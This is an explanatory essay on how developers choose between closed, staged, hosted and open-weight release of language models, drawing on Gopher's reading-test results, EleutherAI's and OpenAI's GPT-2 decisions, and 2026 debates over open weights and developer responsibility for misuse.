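# Releasing a capable language model: the choices developers have and their responsibility for misuse

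## A model that reads like a high-school student, and the ways to release it

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large and varied body of text, to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. This lets one model translate, summarise, answer questions and draft letters. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, has to decide who can use it. The developer may keep the model to itself, let outsiders send it requests over the internet, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Swindlers can use the model to draft letters too, so the developer also has to consider how responsible it is for misuse, the deliberate harm that other people do with the model.

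Gopher is a useful example for both questions. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced it on 8 December 2021. It has 280 billion parameters (in effect, weights), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, which its rival OpenAI had introduced the year before. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind trained Gopher on web pages, books, news and code and tested it on 152 tasks. Earlier language models had published scores for 124 of these tasks, and Gopher beat the best of those scores on 100.

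News coverage focused on the model's reading result. *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021), published in Fortune, reported that the software came near human level on a high-school reading test but fell well short of it in common sense and mathematics. Futurism, a technology news site, summarized this as "close to the reading comprehension of a high schooler".

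### The test behind the headline

The test is RACE, a collection of multiple-choice questions from English exams that teachers in China set for pupils aged 12 to 18. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) gathered nearly 28,000 passages and 98,000 questions from three public websites and divided them into a middle-school and a high-school part. Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct.

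One of their sample passages shows the kind of reading the questions require. A village girl hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him that she cannot afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that she didn't need the letter, because her fiancé had promised to put signs on the envelope, and from these she could see that he was well and had found work. Students must choose the reason she handed the letter back. The option "She had no money" matches her own words, but the right answer is that she already knew what was written in the letter, and a reader has to understand the whole story to choose it. By Lai and colleagues' count, 61% of the high-school questions require some inference, from one sentence or from several, and only 11% can be answered by matching words. The vocabulary and grammar are simpler than those of a news article, though, because the exams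 are for learners of English as a foreign language.

Rae and colleagues gave Gopher a few solved questions followed by a new one, and took the letter with the highest probability as its answer. They did not train it for the exam. Its scores on the high-school part were as follows.

| Who or what answered | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| A 7.1-billion-parameter sibling of Gopher | 30.6% |
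| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 46.8% |
| Megatron-Turing (Microsoft and Nvidia, 530 billion) | 47.9% |
| Paid online workers | 69.4% |
| Gopher (280 billion) | 71.6% |
| ALBERT, after training on RACE | 90.5% |
| Human ceiling | 94.2% |

Rae and colleagues attribute Gopher's large improvement over earlier models to the combination of its size and its training text. Size alone cannot explain it, since Megatron-Turing is nearly twice as big, and neither can the text alone, because the smaller model in the same family was trained on the same text and did little better than chance.

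The human figures need more care than they got in the headlines. The 69.4% comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who answered about 250 high-school questions at a dollar a passage. Lai and colleagues doubted that all of them had read the long passages carefully. The comparison includes no scores from actual high-school students. With so few questions, the margin of error is several points, so Gopher's 2.2-point lead amounts to a tie. On the easier middle-school part, the workers scored 85.1% and Gopher 75.1%. It is more likely that the workers' attention flagged as the passages grew longer than that Gopher matches adults on hard texts but trails them by ten points on easy ones. The 94.2% ceiling is the share of questions that Lai and colleagues judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, not a score that anyone achieved.

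ALBERT's score raises a different doubt, which is that a model may do well on RACE with a very narrow skill. ALBERT has only 223 million parameters by Rae and colleagues' count, less than a thousandth of Gopher's. It reached 90.5% because another team had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on RACE's practice set of almost 88,000 questions with answers. ALBERT may have become a better reader of such passages as a result. It may also have learned patterns in how teachers word right and wrong options, which would let it pick the right one without following the story. Rae and colleagues thought either was possible, and noted that researchers had recently found similar giveaways in several tests of common sense.

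Gopher's lower mark is in one respect more impressive, because the model had no such practice. But the label "high schooler" does not fit its other results. Gopher got 27.3% on reading questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. It got 83.9% on high-school government and politics but 23.7% on high-school mathematics, where guessing earns 25%. Jack Rae, the lead author, said some of its failures came from not understanding well enough what it reads, according to ForkLog, an online news site. Still, the RACE score shows that a model with no special preparation could answer most plain-English exam questions about a page of text. For decisions about release, the lack of preparation matters more than the score, because a model that can take up a new task from a few examples might be quite useful to a swindler, while one that can only answer multiple-choice English exams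 is of little use however well it scores.

### What DeepMind did with the model

DeepMind did not put Gopher on sale. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its vice president of research, told Kahn that commercial use was "not the focus right now". The company published three papers but not the model itself, although Futurism reported that it had "released" Gopher. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) introduced the papers in *Language modelling at scale*, a post on the company's blog. One paper described Gopher, and another described a more economical design. The third, by DeepMind's ethics researchers, set out 21 risks of language models in six areas, including malicious use.

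The blog post doesn't include the weights or any way to use the model. The main paper's model card, a standard fact sheet that accompanies a model, lists DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and says, "We will not make this model available publicly." The card also dates the model to December 2020, a year before the public heard of it. DeepMind kept the training text in-house as well, and it has not published Gopher's weights since.

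Rae and colleagues withheld the model, but they described how they built it in a paper of more than a hundred pages. It covers the number of layers, the mix of training text, the training settings and the mistakes they made. A rival with enough money and computers could have learned a good deal from it about how to build a similar model.

### Six levels of access

Keeping a model in-house is one end of a scale of release options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed the systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the ways of releasing them into six levels.

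| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may read about the model | Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller versions or limited access first, the rest later | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app through which to put requests to the model | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection from their own programs to the model, sometimes with the option of tuning it | GPT-3 |
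| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything that went into making them | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Solaiman placed each system according to how it was first released. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and it is now free to download. Meta developed OPT-175B, and BLOOM was developed by BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers.

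For misuse, the most important division in the scale is between the fourth level (API) and the fifth (downloadable). At the hosted and API levels, which are commonly grouped together as "hosted access", the weights stay on the developer's computers. From the downloadable level on, other people hold the weights, and any release at these levels is called an "open-weight release". Solaiman observes that, in general, the more open a system is, the easier it is for outsiders to examine and the harder it is for the developer to control its risks.

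A developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only approved applicants at several of these levels. It may not end up at the level it chose. Stability AI began by letting people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

Even when a model's weights are public, many people can't run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs eight specialised processors, which cost at least $200,000 excluding servers. Gopher is smaller but of the same order, and its weights would fill 560 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If DeepMind had published them in 2021, universities and companies could have run the model, but a lone swindler most likely could not have. That protection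 would have lasted only until somebody with the hardware let others use the model through a web page. As *Beyond Release* points out, a simple interface makes a model usable by malicious people with little technical skill, whether or not its weights are public.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Solaiman reports that researchers in the field are split about evenly on whether developers are ethically responsible for misuse of a system they release. Some of that disagreement may be over what "responsibility" means. Porter and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of the word in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

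Suppose that DeepMind had published Gopher's weights, and that a fraudster had used them to write thousands of begging letters to pensioners.

DeepMind is *causally* responsible for the fraud if publishing the weights was one of the causes. This is a question of fact and implies no blame, since the people who built the postal service are also among the causes.

Porter and colleagues use "moral responsibility" to mean *being to blame for the harm*, and they divide it into two questions. The first is whether the harm is properly attributable to DeepMind as an author of it. The second is whether DeepMind is liable to moral sanction, so that the pensioners could fairly hold it to account. What DeepMind could foresee, and what it did in response, would presumably matter to both.

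Responsibility can mean *having a duty to prevent misuse*. Some tasks and duties come with a role, and a developer may have some simply because it is the developer. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), expresses this sense as a question: whose duty was it, or is it, to do something about this? The present tense matters because a duty to take precautions exists before any letter goes out, and a developer can neglect it even if, by luck, no fraudster ever turns up.

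DeepMind is *legally liable* if a court could order it to pay compensation or impose a penalty on it. This depends on local law, and DeepMind can be legally liable without being morally responsible, or the reverse.

Some of the four senses depend on others. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both blame and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies their scheme to safety-critical systems, also treats causation as generally necessary for blame but not sufficient. It makes an exception for vicarious responsibility, where a party can be responsible for a harm to which it contributed nothing, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. Under this scheme, an AI system can have tasks, but it cannot be blamed or have duties, which only people and institutions can have.

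When someone in the debate uses the word "responsibility", it helps to ask whether they mean a duty, blame, or an obligation to compensate victims. Rae and colleagues thought many harms were better dealt with downstream, after the model leaves its developer, but wrote that they "share responsibility" for seeing that the necessary safeguards are in place wherever Gopher is used. They were accepting a duty, not conceding that they would be to blame for a fraudster's letters, let alone that they would owe the victims money. Someone can also deny that developers are to blame for misuse and still believe they have a duty to make it harder.

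### Where this reading level stands in 2026

Anyone can now download a model that outscores Gopher on RACE. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports RACE scores for a range of models, which were given three solved examples before each question. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google with four billion parameters, scored about 77%, higher than Gopher did on either part of RACE, though it is one seventieth of Gopher's size. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, scored 88.5% in one setting and 90.4% in another, roughly what ALBERT scored after training on the exam.

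Some of this gain may come from exposure to the test questions. RACE has been free on the web since 2017, and newer models may well have been trained on its questions, whereas Rae and colleagues worked to remove training documents that closely resembled test questions. Exposure probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because small models have improved across many tests at once. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows the company's newer E2B model performing roughly as well as Gemma 3 27B, which has ten times the parameters and scored about 89% on RACE in Wang and colleagues' runs. If E2B also matches it on reading exams, a current model with under three billion parameters reads well above Gopher's level.

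The strongest models have almost no room left to improve on the exam. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker Nvidia, gives RACE scores between 92% and 93.3% for five large open-weight models, which were shown no solved examples. The ceiling for RACE as a whole is 94.5%.

Hardware is no longer an obstacle either. Solaiman and colleagues mention an eight-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the same size as Qwen3-8B, that runs on a personal computer.

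## The case for releasing the model freely

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, formed in July 2020 on the chat service Discord. It wanted to build a copy of GPT-3 and publish the weights, because OpenAI let outsiders use the original only through an API. The group was working on this in 2021, while DeepMind did not release Gopher, its own model of the same kind. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

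Many people told EleutherAI that releasing a large language model freely was dangerous. EleutherAI answered in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which is still the most concise statement of the case for free release.

### EleutherAI's reasons

EleutherAI's main reason for releasing its model freely was safety research. Its members thought the first AI to transform society might be a much larger model with the same design as GPT-3. If so, researchers could learn about its dangers in advance by studying weaker models. GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world.

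Some of this research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out how a model reaches its answers by examining the numbers inside it, while someone with API access usually sees little more than its output text. The models also have to be large, because some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, barely appear in small ones.

A developer could give the weights only to researchers, but then somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. EleutherAI's own members, who were unpaid and mostly from outside the field, might well not have qualified. At least some of the research did follow. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, has pointed to interpretability work by David Bau's laboratory on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the group released in 2021.

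EleutherAI also argued that it was too late to withhold models. It estimated that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage on the day it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Any well-funded organisation could then build one by spending enough on computers, and EleutherAI listed six large models from American, Chinese and South Korean developers as evidence that this was happening. By the same reasoning, DeepMind's paper on Gopher mainly helped rivals that could afford to build such a model, and DeepMind withheld the weights that would have helped researchers who could not.

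EleutherAI assumed, without measuring it, that the most dangerous 1% of actors do over 99% of the harm. If those actors are governments with propaganda budgets, they can train their own models, and withholding the weights stops only people who would have done little damage. That may be right about election interference, but it is less convincing about fraud, where many small swindlers can together do a lot of harm. Those who can't afford to train a model would get no help from a paper describing one, but they could use released weights. The argument also depends on whether rivals really would build the same model.

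Finally, EleutherAI answered critics who expected propagandists to flood public debate with machine-written text. It replied that troll farms (offices full of people paid to post under false names) and social media algorithms were already doing serious damage, and that hiding one tool would not repair it. It argued that researchers needed to study the attacks and develop defences. EleutherAI thought putting a model behind a paid API looked like security theatre, a precaution that costs a company almost nothing and protects nobody. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and noted that society had not banned Photoshop.

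Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that hiring a troll farm would be much cheaper for a propagandist than using a model like GPT-3. He also said that the price of convincing digital content would keep falling whatever EleutherAI did. If he was right about the falling price, troll farms would remain the cheaper option only for a while.

EleutherAI did not want every model to be public. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might be capable of. That is about 3,600 times the size of Gopher, and EleutherAI did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models. Size has since proved a poor guide to capability. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, a thousandth of EleutherAI's example, yet it can find security flaws in software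 and reproduce them, which is well beyond anything GPT-3 could do. EleutherAI's concern about unknown capabilities applies to any model well ahead of its predecessors. By that standard, Gopher was a doubtful case in 2021, since nobody outside DeepMind had tried it.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, objected in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. The essay made the Photoshop comparison two years before EleutherAI did.

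Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. Society has to restrict access to a destructive technology such as the atom bomb, because it kills people whatever they believe. A deceptive technology such as photo editing loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin had his enemies erased from historical pictures when few people knew this was possible. Photoshop later let high-school students do the same, but by Zhang's account it did society almost no harm, because everyone knew about it. He concluded that developers should make the abilities of text generators as widely known as they can.

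Zhang also thought that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be dangerous. In the sample OpenAI featured, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. But after an OpenAI researcher pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page of samples, Zhang added a correction saying that the model's unselected output was much closer to the featured story than he had thought. This argument no longer holds, since current models rarely contradict themselves in this way. His other reasons have held up better. Researchers build on one another's published work, and they can check an extraordinary result only if they have the model.

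Like EleutherAI, Zhang accepted limits on release. He thought nobody should make the most dangerous destructive technologies easily accessible. For an especially dangerous deceptive technology, he suggested publishing the paper first and releasing the code shortly afterward, on a fixed date.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, considered who would have GPT-2 if OpenAI withheld it, and estimated the cost of making a copy. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors in a month. GPT-2 was ten times as large, so 80 processors could probably train it in the same time, at a rental price of about $50,000. Howard doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

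Howard thought the most likely abuse was a foreign power trying to swing an election. Such a power can easily find $100,000, but a small organisation that wants to detect and answer the propaganda often can't. He saw no practical defence except using the same tools, and he expected defenders to do best when there were many of them, as with Wikipedia.

But Howard saw a benefit in withholding too. Others would need at least a couple of months to copy the model, and people could use that time to prepare. He likened a sudden release to a "zero-day" attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before anyone can fix it. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

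### How far the Photoshop comparison holds

Zhang was right that people adapt. Readers who know that a program can write a plausible news story have a reason to check where a story came from. But the public doesn't need the weights to learn what a model can do. People can use a hosted version, and ChatGPT has probably taught more of them about machine writing than any downloadable model has.

People also trust text for different reasons than they trust photographs. They believed photographs because they took them for records of events, but they judge a letter by who seems to have sent it and how much trouble the sender took. If a pensioner received a fluent letter that mentioned her late husband and the street where she grew up, she would once have been right to think that a person had taken the time to write to her. With a language model, a swindler can fake that effort with almost no work.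 As the public becomes aware of this, she may learn to distrust such letters, but then she will have to distrust genuine ones too.

The larger difference from Photoshop is quantity. For most of Photoshop's history, each convincing fake took a person some time to make, whereas a program can write a million different letters and keep writing to whoever replies. If awareness protects 99.9% of recipients, a thousand are still fooled. Some of the harm requires no deception, since an editor or an official who suspects that most of the day's submissions are machine-written still has to sort through them.

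In August 2026 the online publication AI Frontiers reported on new EU and California laws that require AI companies to label their output. Labels may help with text and pictures from hosted services, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home can often leave them off.

Zhang's distinction also leaves out much of what models now do. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers works equally well whether or not the staff have heard of it, so it belongs with the destructive technologies in the respect that mattered to Zhang. The Photoshop comparison was reasonable for GPT-2 and fake news, but it is weak for bulk fraud and fails for hacking. An advocate of free release therefore needs Howard's argument about defenders instead.

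### Leaving the tool to a few companies

Howard was no longer undecided when he wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals that governments set standards for developing powerful models and license their developers. He argued that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a pen or a computer, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. In his view, the only way to rule out misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But the people inside the company still have the whole model and can retrain it, study it and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

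If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, Howard continued, anyone who wants power will need a full model, and will spend about $100 million to train one, steal one, or work their way into the companies and government departments that control them. He feared that those who succeeded could become more powerful than any state, and preferred to regulate what people do with models.

Howard's argument requires a guarantee that a hosted model will never do harm, which is a very strict standard. No developer can give that guarantee, but a safeguard that prevents half the misuse still has some value. This objection doesn't answer his worry about power, which doesn't depend on whether the safeguards work.

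Ben Brooks made a more moderate version of the argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers. He warned of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies depend on AI for everything and must rent it from a handful of firms. With the weights, an auditor can look for hidden faults before a hospital relies on a model, specialists can adapt it to their own work, and users can keep their data private. By Brooks's count, developers had shared 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

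Brooks would permit powerful open-weight models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less restrictive measures can't reduce. He could accept mandatory outside testing before release. He also conceded that an open-weight model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to recall. His conclusion relied on the judgment that the best models of August 2025 gave criminals only negligible advantages. A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander described AI as very good, "maybe superhuman", at hacking in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026).

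Alexander nonetheless takes the worry about power seriously, and describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He is neutral on open weights, expects the government to ban them after the first serious incident, and thinks their advocates deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

Free weights spread power less widely than this language suggests. As Alexander notes, people who download a model can use it, but they can't build a better one without the computers of a large company. They depend on some company's willingness to keep publishing, which may not last. In early 2024, Mark Zuckerberg declared that Meta would build and "open source" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as a human expert (*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, AI Frontiers, 2025). By August 2025, according to Brooks, Meta had delayed its largest open model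 and was citing new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable ones. Still, Meta can't take back models it has already published, whereas a company can switch off a hosted model at any time.

### Who releases weights in 2026, and why

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter organised by Microsoft. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. By 2 August there were 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (2026) by the programmer Simon Willison. The letter argued that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. It also acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

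Most of these arguments come from Howard and Brooks, but the signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) observed in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models would help companies like Nvidia sell more chips.

Amazon's reasons for releasing Ergo on 1 December are similarly mixed. Amazon (2026) said customers had told it that open weights put them in control, because they can run the model on their own machines and adapt it with their own data. Amazon is using Brooks's argument to market the model. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) treated the release as a bid for business customers who want cheaper AI, and Amazon launched a new chip system alongside it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes that the company has tuned Ergo to run on its own chips. Amazon also sells hosted access to Ergo, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners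 See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a much faster version runs on the new chips. Amazon can therefore earn money from many of the people who use Ergo, even though it gives the weights away.

Mistral presents Large 4 as a way to give organisations the power to "own, customize, and control their AI". It calls this sovereign AI, and uses it as its main selling point against American rivals. Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample gave a more specific reason to Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*: companies that build their cyber defences on a model need to know that no supplier will withdraw it. Mistral did not publish the weights at once, but planned about three weeks of testing first with developers, security leaders and government authorities, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter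 text output model*. This is close to the short, fixed-date delay that Zhang proposed in 2019.

The programmer who blogs as antirez makes the argument about defenders too, as do companies with something to sell. He points out that volunteers who maintain free software will miss flaws they could find if a company admitted them to its security programme, while attackers can retrain open-weight models for their own purposes. But wide access protects against hacking only if defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them, and antirez himself thinks models are close to the point where laboratories will need strong common rules.

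Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on most of the public tests. Representatives of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, said in early 2025 that they intended to build AGI and release it openly. Taken at face value, this goes further than EleutherAI did, because AGI would be the sort of unprecedented system that EleutherAI said it would withhold.

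A company that is behind also has a commercial reason to give models away, because a free model takes customers and investors from its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in an email to his board in October 2022. The email became public in a lawsuit, and Willison has reproduced it. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The signatories of the July letter, including OpenAI, say that open weights strengthen competition, but Altman proposed this release to weaken it.

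One way to tell whether a company releases models out of principle or self-interest is to check whether it releases its best model when it is ahead. Brooks saw American companies settling on the opposite policy in 2025, releasing the weights of models behind the frontier and keeping their frontier models closed. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss two days before the stronger GPT-5, which it kept closed. Ergo also fits the pattern, since it solved 65% of Amazon's private set of software tasks, compared with 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. Even EleutherAI had a commercial tie, because the cloud company CoreWeave lent it computers in exchange for an open model that CoreWeave's customers could use. But EleutherAI's volunteers had nothing to sell, so their stated reasons are the easiest to believe.

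### Have the early advocates changed their minds?

EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, warned a US Senate forum about the dangers of growing secrecy and privatisation in AI research. The group now puts less effort into releasing models and more into studying them. It explained in a later post that it made this change because many others had begun to train and release models.

Altman has moved towards openness, at least in what he says. When asked in early 2025 about releasing weights, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025), though he added that not all of his colleagues agreed.

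Leahy left EleutherAI to run Conjecture, an AI safety company that keeps its research private unless it decides that publication is safe. He denies that this was a reversal, saying that EleutherAI only favoured releasing particular models for particular reasons, and the limit in its 2021 post supports his account. He has conceded that publishing GPT-J may have been a mistake, but he doesn't think it was.

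His main concern has shifted since then. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argued that the race to build AGI could end in human extinction. By August 2026 Leahy wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because he thought such a system would be an adversary, not a tool, according to Ashby's *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026). The case for free release assumes that a model is a tool good people can use to defend themselves against bad ones, and Leahy no longer believes this will be true of the most powerful systems.

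## The case for releasing it in stages or not at all

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 from the public and released smaller versions one at a time. This was the first full trial of the idea that a developer should release a capable model slowly, if at all. During this period Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had not yet co-founded EleutherAI, planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's report on the model, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

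### GPT-2 in four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version of the model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It first mentioned releasing the model in stages in an update that May.

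*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, describes how OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-2. A senior staff member recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it had become. The same person said that OpenAI also wanted to set an example, because laboratories that didn't start changing their publishing habits "when it will seem like a big joke" would not be ready when it mattered. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was therefore partly practice, which can be worthwhile even if the model turns out to be harmless.

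| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside it | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A technical paper | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four versions and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report | 6.91 |

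The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, one of four research partners to which OpenAI gave early access. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, and a person picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, which was not significantly different from the real articles. The scores in the table are from a follow-up study that replaced the person with a script that screened out obvious faults. This is closer to how a propagandist would produce text in bulk. Readers often noticed a mistake but explained it away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

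In November OpenAI gave the small gain in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. But OpenAI was comparing the full model with the one it had released in August, which had brought a larger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72. A developer that compares each version only with the last one can end up releasing a much more capable model without any single increase looking dangerous. OpenAI could have avoided this by deciding in February what credibility score would be too high for release.

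OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. The simple detector it published in May was right between 74% and 93% of the time on the full model's output, depending on how the text was generated. The November detector reached about 95%, but OpenAI had written in August that a usable detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. A 95% detector that made mistakes equally often on human and machine text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. The November detector also needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and many online comments are shorter than that.

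Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this output, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. If it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, an investigator would therefore have grounds for suspicion.

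Readers believed the model's text, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors missed too much of its output. OpenAI published the full model anyway because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and because others could by then build a copy. It also wanted to complete its trial of staged release as an example for later developers.

### The complaint that OpenAI had shown no evidence

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI within weeks of the announcement. It objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without a proper risk assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model while researchers could not. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and no outsider could correct them. The EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2.

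The EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair, and then tells the public. With fake news, no company can make the repair, and in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. The EFF argued that no finite delay would reduce the danger, which would grow as powerful institutions built their own versions. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model.

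Some AI researchers doubted that there was anything new to fear. Shevlane quotes one who joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

OpenAI's main response came in May, when it announced the stages and the partnerships and published about 250,000 samples of text from each version for outsiders to study. This met only a small part of the demand for academic access. The team behind GROVER, a rival text generator, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered them a demonstration of a smaller version without the weights, so they built their own model. In April, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned colleagues that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. The EFF was right that OpenAI had too little evidence, and giving so few outsiders access made the shortage worse.

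Still, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have met the demand for evidence by publishing the model. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that open release lets the whole field find out whether a model can be misused, but that if it can, "at that point, it's too late". The solution is to give many more outsiders access to the model under contract before publishing anything. OpenAI found this slow because it had to negotiate each agreement separately. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms.

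### Why an uncertain developer might wait

The main argument for delay, as in the student's remark, is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back weights it has already published. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, write that open release has no "undo" function. The developer can't reliably repair a published model either, because people who want the dangerous version will keep it even after a corrected one is issued.

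The fact that a release cannot be undone justifies waiting only if the delay is useful. The developer may learn how dangerous the model is, and other people may prepare, for example by building detectors or teaching the public what to look out for.

Waiting to publish a model can be better even when publishing it at once would probably do good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Publishing the model does one unit of good a month if it is safe and five units of harm a month if it is dangerous. Over two years, publishing at once has an expected value of 24 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5) = 9.6 units. If the developer instead waits six months, finds out for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe, the expected value is 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 units.

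If the developer learns nothing in those six months and then publishes anyway, the figure is 18 × 0.4 = 7.2, which is worse than not waiting. On these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 27% chance of settling the question. If the developer could withdraw the model, it would do best to release it immediately, watch it for six months, and withdraw it if it proved dangerous, which gives 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 5 × 6 = 18.6. This is a reason to prefer hosted access to both open release and withholding, provided the developer notices the harm and withdrawal stops it.

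In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), a reply to Hugh Zhang's essay, Stanford student Eric Zelikman argued for using the interval. He agreed with Zhang that public awareness helps, but asked what people would have to give up to adapt. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments against net neutrality, and the fraud was discovered because the comments were almost identical, whereas GPT-2 could make each one different.

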